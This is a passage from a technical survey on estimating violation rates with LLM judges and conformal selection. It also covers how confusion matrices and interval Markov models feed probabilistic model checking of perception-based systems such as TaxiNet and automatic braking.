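Developers who label outputs to calibrate a judge could instead estimate the violation rate by counting the violations in those labels. Lee and colleagues work out when calibrating a judge gives a more precise estimate. If the judge's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15% even at a violation rate of 50%, where a judge helps most. At a violation rate of 2%, the same formula requires error rates below about 1.9%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

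Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with newer models on exam questions in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They had eight models grade each other's answers, which gave 56 pairings. Calibrating the judge took fewer labels than direct checking in only six pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. In the best case for calibration, GPT-5.5 graded the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and direct checking needed 1.45 times as many labels. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but calibrating it took four times as many labels as direct checking. The comparison even favours the judges, because it ignores the cost of their verdicts and the work of finding enough wrong answers for calibration.

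These comparisons use the Rogan-Gladen formula. PPI++ can give a poor judge little weight, so with enough labels it should do no worse than the labels alone. Choi and colleagues suggest dividing the outputs into groups by the model's stated confidence, then labeling a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels for GPT-5.5, the typical error was 2.5 points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. When they labeled the same number from every group instead, the error rose to 4.6 points because most of the answers were in a few large groups.

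*AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that measures authoritarian leanings in language models, applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to a classifier's verdicts. It estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the test data and the human-labelled examples. Resampling the labelled examples is essential because an interval based on the test data alone would treat m and f as exact.

### Conformal selection

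A developer with a batch of outputs may want to choose which ones to release. Conformal selection limits the expected share of violations among those it releases, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. It has four steps:

1. Label n randomly chosen outputs from the same source and have the checker score them.
2. For each possible threshold, count the labelled violations that would pass. Call this number v.
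3. Estimate how many violations would pass in a new batch of N outputs as N(v + 1)/(n + 1).
4. Choose the highest threshold at which this estimate is at most a share ε of the outputs released.

In the table of 10,000 cases, v is 10 at the current threshold. For a new batch of 1,000, the estimate is 1.1 violations among about 883 released outputs, or 0.12%. If the developer accepts 1%, the threshold can be much higher. In the bell-curve model, the checker would then pass nearly all acceptable outputs and about half of all violations. At a limit of just over 2%, the checker could pass everything. The method therefore limits how many violations users see, but it does not ensure that the checker catches most violations.

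The guarantee is again an average, so a particular batch can contain a larger share of violations. The labelled cases must also include violations at their usual rate, while conformal calibration can use violations collected deliberately.

*Conformal Alignment* (2024) adapted conformal selection, previously used for job hiring and drug discovery, to the outputs of language models and other large models. It uses common uncertainty measures to train a small model that predicts whether an output is acceptable, and finds that logistic regression or a random forest is often sufficient. *Optimized Conformal Selection* (2024) lets developers also use the data to construct the score, and includes tests on language models.

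*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* addresses a related problem by limiting the error rate among the verdicts a judge gives. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the case to a person. The error rate stays below a set limit with a chosen high probability over the calibration data. That limit covers wrong flags and wrong passes together, so if only a tenth of the verdicts are passes, a 5% limit would still allow half of the passed outputs to be violations.

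## Confusion matrices inside probabilistic model checking

The methods so far count errors on separate cases, but a vehicle makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects what its camera sees next. Probabilistic model checking uses the checker's measured error rates to calculate the chance of an accident over the whole run.

### Markov chains and temporal properties

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for every move from one state to another. The probabilities don't depend on how the system reached its current state. Suppose a car has three camera frames in which to notice a pedestrian, and its detector misses the pedestrian in each frame with probability 5%. The chain starts in the state "first frame". It moves to "braking" with probability 95% and to "second frame" with probability 5%. The second frame works the same way, and a miss in the third frame leads to "collision".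 The probability of reaching "collision" is 0.05³, or 0.0125%.

Engineers write their questions about a chain in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Linear temporal logic describes single runs, as in "always, if a pedestrian is waiting, the car does not enter the crossing". Probabilistic computation tree logic adds probabilities, so that P=?[F collision] means "what is the probability that the system eventually reaches a collision?"

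A probabilistic model checker takes a chain and a formula and calculates the answer. PRISM and Storm are two widely used examples. If the formula covers a fixed number of steps, the program can start from the initial state and update the probability of each state one step at a time. If there is no limit, it solves a system of equations. Unlike the result of a simulation, the result has no sampling error, but it is only as accurate as the chain the engineers wrote down.

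### Replacing the camera and the network with a table

In a vehicle that steers by camera, the camera takes an image, a neural network estimates the vehicle's state from it, a controller chooses an action, the vehicle moves, and the cycle repeats. The controller and the vehicle's motion are fairly easy to model, but the camera and the network are harder because the same position can produce countless different images.

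The solution is to replace both with a table that gives, for every true state s and estimate y, the probability α(s, y) that the network outputs y when the vehicle is in state s. Engineers fill in the table by collecting labelled images for each true state, running the network on them and counting its outputs. The counts form a confusion matrix with one row for each true state, and dividing each row by its total turns the counts into probabilities. For the pass/flag checker in the running example, the "violation" row would be 95% flag and 5% pass (the miss rate), and the "acceptable" row would be 10% flag (the false-alarm rate) and 90% pass.

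The next step is to combine the table with the controller and the vehicle's motion. If the controller responds to estimate y with action g(y), and that action takes the vehicle from state s to state f(s, g(y)), then

P(s → s′) = Σ α(s, y), summing over the estimates y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′.

These probabilities define a Markov chain for the whole system. The size of the table depends on the number of states and possible estimates, so the method works for a network of any size, and engineers do not need to examine the network's internals.

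The table also partly solves an earlier problem, that a miss rate measured on one system may be wrong for another. Each row applies to one true state, so it remains valid if a new controller visits the states in different proportions, even though the network's overall accuracy would change. This holds only if the mix of images within each state stays the same.

### The TaxiNet study

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. The system's network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. The paper divides position into five classes (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and heading into three (left, straight and right).

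Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images. TaxiNet classified position correctly in 62% of them and heading correctly in 70%. Its heading predictions were as follows.

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

TaxiNet was much better at recognising when the aircraft was pointing left than when it was pointing right, and the researchers think the camera's position may be the reason. It occasionally confused left with right, but it never mistook a position left of the centre line for one on the far right, or the reverse.

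The researchers wanted the probability of two kinds of failure. The aircraft leaves the taxiway if it is more than 8 metres from the centre line, and it makes a heading error if it turns more than 35 degrees away from straight, because it would then be hard to manoeuvre. The controller chooses between three actions:

| Estimated position | Estimated heading left | Estimated heading straight | Estimated heading right |
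|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Left or far left | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| Right or far right | go straight | turn left | turn left |

### Two decisions by hand

The researchers published the full PRISM model, so readers can work out the first few decisions by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight. At the centre, TaxiNet estimates the position as centre with probability 84.2%, left with 1.0% and right with 14.8%. The model treats position and heading estimates as independent, so their probabilities multiply.

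At the first decision, the correct action is to go straight. The aircraft wrongly turns right if TaxiNet estimates

- centre and heading left: 0.842 × 0.304 = 25.60%
- left, with a heading of left or straight: 0.010 × 0.979 = 0.98%

The total is 26.6%. The same method gives 12.1% for a left turn and 61.4% for going straight. In the model, a right turn from this position takes the aircraft to the right of the centre line, pointing right, and a left turn does the opposite.

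A second turn in the same direction causes a heading error. When the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, TaxiNet estimates its position as centre with probability 33.9% and left with 0.1%. The controller then turns right again if the estimates are

- centre and heading left: 0.339 × 0.107 = 3.63%
- left, with a heading of left or straight: 0.001 × 0.484 = 0.05%

That makes 3.68%. After a wrong left turn, the chance of another left turn is only about 0.004%, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading so well. If the aircraft went straight at the first decision, it is still pointing straight, so one turn cannot cause a heading error. The probability of a heading error after two decisions is therefore

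0.2658 × 0.0368 + 0.1207 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.98%.

TaxiNet gets the heading wrong in 30% of images, but the probability of a heading error after two decisions is only about 1%, because the controller corrects most mistakes at the next decision. Almost all of the risk comes from two entries in the heading confusion matrix, straight mistaken for left and right mistaken for left. Overall accuracy does not distinguish these errors from the others.

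The risk grows with the length of the run. The aircraft can first leave the taxiway at the third decision, with a probability of 0.91%, and by then the probability of a heading error has risen to 1.7%. Continuing the calculation gives about a 17% chance of either failure within ten decisions and nearly 50% within thirty. These figures are of little use for judging a real aircraft, because the researchers used a very simple model of its motion, in which a single turn away from a straight heading always moves the aircraft one position class sideways. They had also not yet checked the model against hardware simulations.

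PRISM answers such a question for a 30-step run in less than a tenth of a second. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but could do so only for runs of up to four steps.

### A guard that rejects unreliable images

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a runtime guard, which checks each image before the controller uses TaxiNet's output. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of activity inside the network that always occurred with errors of more than 1 metre in position or 5 degrees in heading. One such pattern occurred in 755 of those images. The guard rejects any image that produces one of the selected patterns, and the camera then takes another.

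Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed the guard. On these, accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. The effect on safety was larger, as both failure probabilities fell by more than half. With the new tables, the probability of a heading error after two decisions falls from 0.98% to 0.43%, and the probability of leaving the taxiway at the third decision falls from 0.91% to 0.40%. Most of the improvement in heading errors comes from one entry, the rate at which TaxiNet mistakes right for left, which falls from 10.7% to 4.8%.

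If the guard rejects several images in a row, the system aborts. The researchers report that this is very unlikely. With a limit of ten images, the probability for any one decision is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. That calculation assumes that each new image has an 82.1% chance of passing, regardless of earlier rejections. If the guard rejected the first image because of glare, it would probably reject the next one too, so the system would abort much more often. The model also keeps the aircraft in place while the camera tries again, whereas a real aircraft would continue to move without guidance.

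### The pedestrian crossing and the limits of recall

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) gives a general method for building a Markov chain to check requirements written in linear temporal logic. For each state and each possible output of the network, the algorithm finds the state to which the controller would move the system and adds the probability of that output to the corresponding transition. The paper proves that the chain has the same probability of meeting a requirement as the system itself, provided that classification errors are the only source of randomness.

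Their example is a car on a road divided into 65 cells, with a crossing beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is waiting, but not if there is another object or nothing there. It must never stop before cell 56. The car classifies the scene at every step. It slows to a crawl if it detects another object, speeds up if it detects nothing, and follows a plan for stopping at cell 56 if it detects a pedestrian.

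In one of their confusion matrices, the network recognises a pedestrian with probability 10/15, reports an object with probability 2/15, and reports an empty scene with probability 3/15. A car that starts at speed 10 has to slow down at every step to stop in time. It needs nine answers of "pedestrian" or "object", followed by one of "pedestrian". The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper prints 0.895, but the product is 0.0895.)

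Developers of self-driving cars often try to maximise recall for pedestrians, which is one minus the miss rate. This usually lowers precision, the share of "pedestrian" answers that are right. Badithela and colleagues found that higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but also more likely to stop when there was none.

The trade-off is easiest to see in a car with a top speed of 1, because only its last reading matters. With 80% recall and 95% precision, their formulas imply that the car stops for 80% of pedestrians and stops needlessly at 2% of other crossings. With 99% recall and 70% precision, it stops for 99% of pedestrians and stops needlessly at 21% of other crossings. If a pedestrian is waiting at one crossing in ten, the car does the right thing at 96% of crossings in the first case and 81% in the second.

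Badithela concludes in a later thesis chapter, *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, that maximising pedestrian recall might not make the system safer overall. That is true if a needless stop counts as a safety violation, as it does in these requirements. Higher recall still protects pedestrians in this example, so the conclusion depends on how much harm needless stops cause, which the method does not measure.

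The thesis chapter also shows how much the result depends on what counts as an error. Badithela calculated the probability of stopping correctly in three ways, using the same detector and driving data. The detector, which uses laser range data, recognised 63% of 23,500 pedestrians in nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. But a car that has to brake for a group only needs to know that someone is there, so Badithela built a second matrix that records whether the detector noticed at least one pedestrian at a given distance. This gave a higher probability of stopping correctly. That probability may be too high, because noticing a pedestrian behind the car would count as a success even if the detector missed one in front of it. Dividing the area around the car into smaller patches gave a result in between.

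All the probabilities were far below the 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ that such systems are often expected to achieve. Badithela attributes this partly to using a single type of sensor and partly to leaving out tracking, which lets a car remember a pedestrian it has already seen.

The calculation also works in reverse, from a requirement on the system to a limit on the miss rate. In one example, the car must stop for a pedestrian with probability at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crossing. Badithela found that this requires a recall of at least 1.02 − 0.063d. At a distance of 1, the detector may miss at most about 4% of pedestrians.

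### DeepDECS: designing the controller from the matrix

So far the controller has been fixed. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) presents DeepDECS, a method that uses the confusion matrix to design the controller. In the paper's main example, a robot travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving machine. At each waypoint, a network predicts whether the robot is on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to go or wait. The probability that the robot completes its journey without a collision must be at least 0.9, and the journey should also be quick.

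DeepDECS has three stages:

1. Run the network on labelled test cases, along with one or more checks of whether each prediction is trustworthy, and make a separate confusion matrix for every combination of check results.
2. Take a Markov chain that assumes perfect predictions, and add the errors from those matrices.
3. Leave the controller's choices open as parameters, such as the probability of going after a "collision" prediction, and search for values that meet the requirements and offer the best trade-offs between safety and speed.

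One check is whether the network's confidence is at least 80% after an adjustment that makes its scores more realistic. Another is whether small changes to the input would change the prediction.

A small example shows why separate matrices help. Suppose the robot is on a collision course at 20% of attempts, and the network has the usual miss rate of 5% and false-alarm rate of 10%. The robot goes if the network predicts no collision. Otherwise it waits and tries again in a new situation. The chance of a collision at each waypoint is the false omission rate:

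(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 1.4%.

The robot has a 91% chance of avoiding collisions over seven waypoints, which meets the 90% requirement. If a check accepts 80% of predictions, and the accepted predictions have a miss rate of 2% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the rest must have a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 30% to give the same overall rates. A controller that moves the robot only after an accepted prediction of no collision has a 96% chance of completing the journey safely, but needs about 1.6 attempts per waypoint instead of 1.4.

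Calinescu and colleagues describe the resulting controllers as guaranteed to meet the requirements. That guarantee assumes the estimated matrices are correct. Searching through many controllers also favours those that benefit from an underestimated error rate, much as with the twenty judge prompts earlier. A developer should therefore measure the error rates again on new data once the controller is chosen.

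*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses a network that outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate, and a safety shield that limits the agent's actions for that set. The table gives the probability of each set. Because the deployed agent can still choose among the permitted actions, the model is a Markov decision process, a Markov chain with some choices left open. A model checker can calculate the worst result any sequence of choices could produce.

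### How the assumptions can bias the result

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the distribution of images stays fixed and that their test images are independent draws from it. The calculated risk is too high if the images in use are easier than the test images, and too low if they are harder. In *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, for example, Fan and Lin (2025) used a DeepDECS-style model with a miss rate of 4.8% and calculated a 93.5% probability that the robot would avoid a collision. In new surroundings the miss rate rose to 92.3%, and the calculated probability fell to 78.8%. In one of their simulations, the robot was slightly less safe with the outdated network than with random guesses. Retraining the network and redesigning the controller brought average safety back above 90%.

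The chain also assumes that errors at different times are independent, given the true state. As with the two leak detectors earlier, this makes the estimated risk too low when an accident requires several errors that share a cause. If the detector in the three-frame example misses the same pedestrians in every frame, the probability of a collision is 5% instead of 0.0125%. In the TaxiNet example, a heading error requires turning right by mistake twice. If the conditions that cause the second mistake also cause the first, the probability of a heading error after two decisions could reach 3.7% instead of 0.98%.

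Lighting is a common cause of this kind. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) reports that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% on bright images and 54% on dark ones, and uses a separate table for each condition. Suppose half of all runs are bright and half are dark. A single table built from the same mix of images would have an average error rate of 27%, which gives a 7.5% chance of two wrong headings in a row. The true chance is 11%, because the lighting stays the same throughout each run.

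Assuming that errors are independent can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. The car that starts at speed 10 needs ten suitable answers in a row, which happens 9% of the time if the errors are independent. If the network instead gave the same answer at every step, the car would stop whenever that answer was "pedestrian", or 67% of the time. Correlated errors are less harmful in this case because a single error can cause a failure, so fewer runs fail when the errors are concentrated in a few of them.

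The TaxiNet model also treats position and heading errors as independent. The researchers did this to keep the model simple, and they note that a single table for both would be more precise. A second wrong right turn usually requires TaxiNet to get both position and heading wrong in the same image, and the two separate tables do not show how often that happens. The probability of a heading error after two decisions is about 3.4% if the errors coincide as often as the tables allow, and zero if the dangerous combinations never occur. The 0.98% in the hand calculation is one of many values consistent with the tables.

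An error that never occurred in the test images has a probability of zero in the chain, which may be too low but cannot be too high. TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, but the 95% upper bound on the probability of that mistake is about 0.14%. Using this bound instead of zero would raise the result of the hand calculation only from 0.98% to 0.99%. When Păsăreanu and colleagues included unseen errors in a similar short run, their confidence interval for heading errors also changed very little.

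The effect is much greater if one unseen error is enough to cause an accident. Suppose a detector catches all 299 violations in a test. The chain would then put the probability of an accident at zero for a run of any length. But the test is consistent with a miss rate of 1%, and at that rate the chance of at least one miss in 100 independent violations is 63%.

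## Intervals in place of estimated probabilities

The chains in the previous section treat every measured error rate as exact. In the three-frame pedestrian example, a miss rate of 5% gave a collision probability of 0.0125%. If that 5% comes from 10 misses in 200 violations, the 95% upper limit is 8.3%, which would give a collision probability of 0.057%, more than four times as high.

A team that relies on the estimate can therefore approve an unsafe system. Suppose the collision probability must not exceed 0.02%. A detector with a true miss rate of 7% breaks this limit, because 0.07³ is 0.034%. But it has about a 25% chance of missing 11 or fewer of 200 test violations, and the chain then gives 0.017% or less. Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson (2016) report in *FACT* that estimates often made the systems in their case studies seem to meet their requirements when the data supported that conclusion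 only at low confidence levels.

### The worst case within the intervals

An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability in the chain with an interval. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and each state has one or more possible actions. For each action, the probability of moving to another state has a lower and an upper limit. The intervals represent uncertainty in the data, and the actions represent choices the model leaves open, such as what another driver does or where exactly the car is within a one-metre cell.

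In one example, a car has three states: approaching a pedestrian, stopped and collision. In each camera frame, its detector reports a pedestrian, an unknown object or an empty road. The car stops on "pedestrian", slows down and waits for another frame on "object", and hits the pedestrian on "empty road". Testers have run the detector on 200 labelled frames that show a pedestrian.

| Report | Next state | Frames | Estimate | Interval |
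|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Stopped | 180 | 90% | 83.8–94.4% |
| Object | Approaching | 15 | 7.5% | 3.7–13.2% |
| Empty road | Collision | 5 | 2.5% | 0.6–6.6% |

These are Clopper-Pearson intervals with 98.3% confidence each, so by the union bound all three hold with at least 95% confidence.

With the estimates, the probability V of an eventual collision satisfies V = 2.5% + 7.5% × V, which gives 2.7%. To find the worst case, a model checker must keep the sum of the three probabilities at 100%, so it cannot use the upper limits for "object" and "empty road" together. It first gives each move its lower limit, for a total of 88.1%. It then assigns the remaining 11.9% to the most dangerous next state until that state reaches its upper limit, and gives whatever is left to the next most dangerous. Collision rises to 6.6%, approaching rises to 9.6%, and stopped stays at its lower limit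 of 83.8%. V then satisfies V = 6.6% + 9.6% × V, which gives about 7.3%.

In a larger model, the danger of each state isn't given in advance. The checker starts with a danger of 1 for collision states and 0 for all others, then repeats the calculation for every state until the values settle. Where a state has several actions, it uses the one with the highest risk.

This gives a nested guarantee that, with 95% confidence over the labelled frames, the probability of a collision is at most 7.3%. If the requirement were 5%, the estimate of 2.7% would pass but the interval model would not. Ten times as many frames with the same proportions would lower the worst case to about 3.8%, which would pass.

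*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also requires the lower limit on the probability of every possible move to be above zero, because the solving algorithms need the set of possible moves to stay the same throughout the intervals. Clopper-Pearson gives a lower limit of zero for an error that never occurred in testing, so engineers would have to replace that zero with a tiny positive number. This does not change the upper limit, which matters more for safety.

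### FACT: from counts to an interval for the whole system

FACT is a tool that calculates a confidence interval for a system property directly from observed counts. It takes a Markov chain with unknown probabilities, a property such as "the system eventually reaches a collision", and the number of times each move occurred. It then works in four steps:

1. Derive a formula for the property in terms of the unknown probabilities. In the example above, it is c / (1 − a), where c is the probability of moving to "collision" and a is the probability of staying in "approaching".
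2. Calculate intervals for the probabilities from the counts.
3. Find the smallest and largest values of the formula within those intervals, while the probabilities of leaving each state still add up to 100%.
4. If asked, try other ways of dividing the confidence among the states, and keep the one that gives the narrowest result.

*Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2015) presents the theory behind FACT and tests it on a simulated web application whose true probabilities were known. FACT needed more data when the true figure was closer to the required one. One requirement was that at least 88% of requests succeed within four operations. The true figure was more than four percentage points higher, and FACT confirmed that the requirement was met with 99% confidence from 10,000 observations of each uncertain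 state. Another requirement was that at least 99.5% of requests succeed overall. The true figure was less than half a percentage point higher, and reaching the same confidence took 100,000 observations.

FACT was much less successful with the TaxiNet model of an aircraft steering along a taxiway. Within two hours, Păsăreanu and colleagues got results only up to a horizon setting of 4, which allows just three decisions, and they had to leave out moves that never occurred in the test images. When they included those moves, FACT reached a setting of 3 for heading errors without the runtime guard and gave no results for the other cases. Including the moves increased the time for one calculation from 5.8 seconds to 140.7 seconds.

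The formula in the first step grows quickly with the length of the run, so finding its minimum and maximum becomes a hard optimisation problem. The intervals for the chance that the guard aborts the run, which is around one in a million, also did not always widen as the confidence level rose, as they should. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software could not handle such small numbers.

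In the TaxiNet model, sampling error creates less uncertainty than not knowing how often position and heading errors coincide. The hand calculation in the previous section gave a 0.98% probability of a heading error after two decisions. Clopper-Pearson intervals for the four table entries that matter most turn this into a range of roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. Not knowing how often the two errors coincide produced the much wider earlier range of zero to about 3.4%, which would not shrink if engineers added more images to the same tables.

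An interval Markov decision process avoids the long formula because the model checker works on one state at a time. But the model checker can then treat one unknown probability as if it had different values in different states. Suppose an accident happens only if the detector sees an object in one frame and loses it in the next, and the detection probability p is the same in both frames but known only to lie between 40% and 60%. The accident probability is p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 25%. If the model represents the two frames as separate states, the model checker can use a detection probability of 60% for the first and 40% for the second, which gives 0.6 × (1 − 0.4) = 36%. This bound is valid but looser than necessary. In TaxiNet, all five positions share the same heading table, so an interval model would have this problem too.

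### Dividing the confidence among table entries

A system-level bound needs all its intervals to be right at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the permitted error α equally among the table entries. If the checker misses none, about 300 violations are enough to support a 1% limit on a single miss rate at 95% confidence. If that rate is one of 100, its share of α is 0.05%, and it needs about 760. Each entry therefore needs about 2.5 times as much data, but the total grows mostly because there are 100 entries to collect data for. Using separate tables for bright and dark images, as Watson and colleagues do, doubles the number of entries and leaves less data for each one.

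The permitted error need not be divided equally among the probabilities. If the system property depends almost entirely on one probability, that one should get nearly all of the error. For the formula 0.9x + 0.0001y, Calinescu and colleagues suggest 95.1% confidence for x and about 99.9% for y. The interval for y becomes much wider, but this hardly affects the result.

FACT multiplies the confidence levels for different states instead of adding their errors, which assumes that the observations from different states are independent. With two states and 95% overall confidence, each state is allowed an error of 2.53%, compared with 2.5% under the union bound, so the gain is negligible.

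In one example, the web application was required to handle at least 2% of requests without the web server or the file server. Of 5,884 requests, 3,174 were for static content, and a cache answered 187 of these, so the estimate was 3.2%. With the confidence divided equally between the two states involved, FACT gave an interval of 1.95% to 4.61%, which was inconclusive because it included values below 2%. After 85 rounds of searching for a better division, the interval narrowed to 2.08% to 4.49%, and Calinescu and colleagues concluded that the application met the requirement.

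That search weakens the guarantee. The proof covers a division fixed in advance, but the algorithm tries many and keeps the one that gives the narrowest interval for the observed counts. As with choosing among thresholds or judge prompts, an interval selected this way can be wrong more than 5% of the time. Testers can avoid this by using the formula and the planned sample sizes to choose the division before they see the results.

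The search was also unnecessary here. Clopper-Pearson intervals for the two probabilities, with the allowed error split equally between them and the same overall confidence, give a range of about 2.6% to 3.8%. This range is less than half as wide as FACT's and clearly above 2%.

### Error rates that vary within a state

So far, each state has had a single error rate. But a detector's miss rate usually changes continuously with distance, while a model checker needs a finite number of states. If a state covers all distances from 30 to 40 metres, the measured rate is an average over that range, and the true rate at 40 metres may be much higher. More data would make the average more precise but would not remove this difference.

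Cleaveland and colleagues account for both problems in an automatic braking system, using labelled data that record the distance to an obstacle and whether the detector saw it. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the range of distances into bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of data points.
2. Calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval for the detection probability in each bin, with an error level of α divided by the number of bins.
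3. Fit a logistic regression, a smooth S-shaped curve, to all the data. Find the difference δ between the highest and lowest values of the curve within each bin, then lower the bottom of that bin's interval by δ and raise the top by δ.

They combine these intervals with a model of the controller and the car's motion to form an interval Markov decision process. A car in one distance cell may move to either of two others, depending on its exact position, so the model leaves the move open as a choice. The PRISM model checker then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities that the car stays safe.

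Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the true probability lies between these two values with confidence at least 1 − α. (The printed theorem omits the confidence level, but it appears in the proof.) The theorem assumes that the model of the controller and the motion includes everything the real car can do, and that δ is at least as large as the true variation in the detection probability within each bin. They do not prove the second assumption, but say it largely held in their experiments, and leave the theory to future work.

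A simple example shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose a detector sees an obstacle 90% of the time throughout a five-metre bin, except in one half-metre stretch where a lamp post hides part of the obstacle and detection falls to 10%. The average for the bin is 82%. A smooth S-shaped curve would change by only a few percentage points across the bin, so the widened interval would stay far above 10%. More data of the same kind would not help, because the fitted curve cannot represent such a dip.

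### Choosing the size of the bins

Wider bins have narrower Clopper-Pearson intervals because each bin contains more data and the permitted error is split among fewer bins. But the detection probability varies more within a wide bin, which makes δ larger. The next table shows this trade-off for the detection curve in Cleaveland and colleagues' synthetic experiment, 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(d − 35))), where d is the distance in metres. It assumes 100 labelled frames per metre over a 50-metre range and 95% overall confidence. Each row describes a bin centred at 35 metres, where the detection probability is 0.5.

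| Bin width | Frames per bin | Sampling margin | Widening δ | Final interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 100 | ±16.1 points | ±2.5 points | 31–69% |
| 2 m | 200 | ±10.9 points | ±5.0 points | 34–66% |
| 5 m | 500 | ±6.3 points | ±12.4 points | 31–69% |
| 10 m | 1,000 | ±4.1 points | ±24.5 points | 21–79% |

With this much data, two-metre bins give the narrowest interval of the four. With more data, the best width would be smaller, because more data shrinks the sampling margin but not δ. Smaller bins also produce a larger model, which takes longer to check. Engineers should choose the width before looking at the resulting safety bounds, for the same reason that they should fix the division of confidence in advance.

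### The emergency-braking experiments

In both experiments, the car starts 50 metres from a stationary obstacle, moving towards it at 20 metres per second, and must stay more than 5 metres from it. If the detector sees the obstacle, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking, depending on the distance and speed. If the detector misses it, the car does not brake at that step.

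The first experiment replaced the detector with random draws from the curve above, so the true detection probabilities were known. Cleaveland and colleagues compared their full method with versions that skipped the widening, used plain estimates, or took their intervals from the logistic regression alone. They tried a range of bin widths.

The full method's range contained the safety probability seen in simulation at every bin width, although the range was very wide for large bins. Without the widening, the method worked only for very small bins. The plain estimates behaved similarly but gave narrower ranges. The logistic regression's own intervals were almost perfect, as expected, because the true curve was logistic. For the same reason, this experiment is a weak test of whether δ is large enough. With the widening reduced to 70% of δ, the range still contained the simulated value, so the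 full widening may be more cautious than necessary.

The second experiment used YOLO11, a neural network for detecting objects, in the CARLA driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues collected 181,000 labelled frames from 500 drives at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran the braking system 500 times, and the car crashed in 330 runs, a rate of 66% with a 95% interval of 62% to 70%.

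| Method | Did its range contain the safety probability from the 500 runs? |
|---|---|
| Plain estimates | Never |
| Intervals without widening | Only for small bins |
| Logistic regression's own intervals | Not for small bins |
| Full method | At every bin width tested |

The result for plain estimates is the strongest evidence for using intervals. It cannot be due to a shortage of data alone, since each five-metre bin had thousands of frames. The full method's success is harder to interpret, because a wide enough range will contain the right answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. The test also covered only one type of obstacle and one starting position and speed.

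The number of frames probably overstates the evidence. On average, each drive contributed about nine consecutive frames to every five-metre bin, but the Clopper-Pearson calculation treats them as independent. If all nine frames from a drive gave the same answer, each bin would have only 500 independent results, and the intervals should be about three times as wide.

Like the chains in the previous section, the interval model assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, given the car's state. Intervals do not correct for this, because the worst-case calculation still multiplies the probabilities for each frame. Testers can correct the sample size by counting whole drives instead of frames, but to fix the model they would have to add the shared cause of the errors, such as glare, to its states.

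### Intervals in a runtime monitor

Engineers can also use interval models while a system is running. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, consider a monitor that receives noisy sensor readings and must estimate the probability of a violation within the next few steps. Their example is an aircraft approaching a runway with vehicles on it. The monitor cannot observe the vehicles' true positions directly, so it must infer them from the sequence of readings.

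Skurka and colleagues use simulation runs to learn a Markov model in which the true state is hidden and the transition probabilities are intervals. After each sequence of readings, the monitor calculates the highest risk that any probabilities within the intervals would give. To do this, it converts the interval model into an ordinary Markov decision process, and the time required grows polynomially with the number of readings. The learning procedure checks where the model's risk estimates are imprecise and collects more runs to refine those parts.

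If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the monitor never reports a lower risk than an ideal monitor that knows them exactly. The learned model also provably approaches the best possible one as the number of refinements grows. Because this result only describes the long run, it does not by itself give a confidence level for a model learned from a fixed number of simulations.

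## Guarantees for a whole run of decisions

Suppose each decision a system makes fails with probability 0.1%, and a run has 1,000 decisions. The probability that a run contains at least one failure can range from 0.1% to 100%, depending on how the failures are related.

The union bound adds the 1,000 failure probabilities and gives an upper bound of 100% on the chance of at least one failure per drive. This bound holds however the failures depend on each other, but at 100% it provides no guarantee. The true probability can also be 100%. For example, if every drive passes the same tunnel exit, where glare always blinds the detector for one frame, and the detector works everywhere else, then only one decision in 1,000 fails, but every drive contains a failure.

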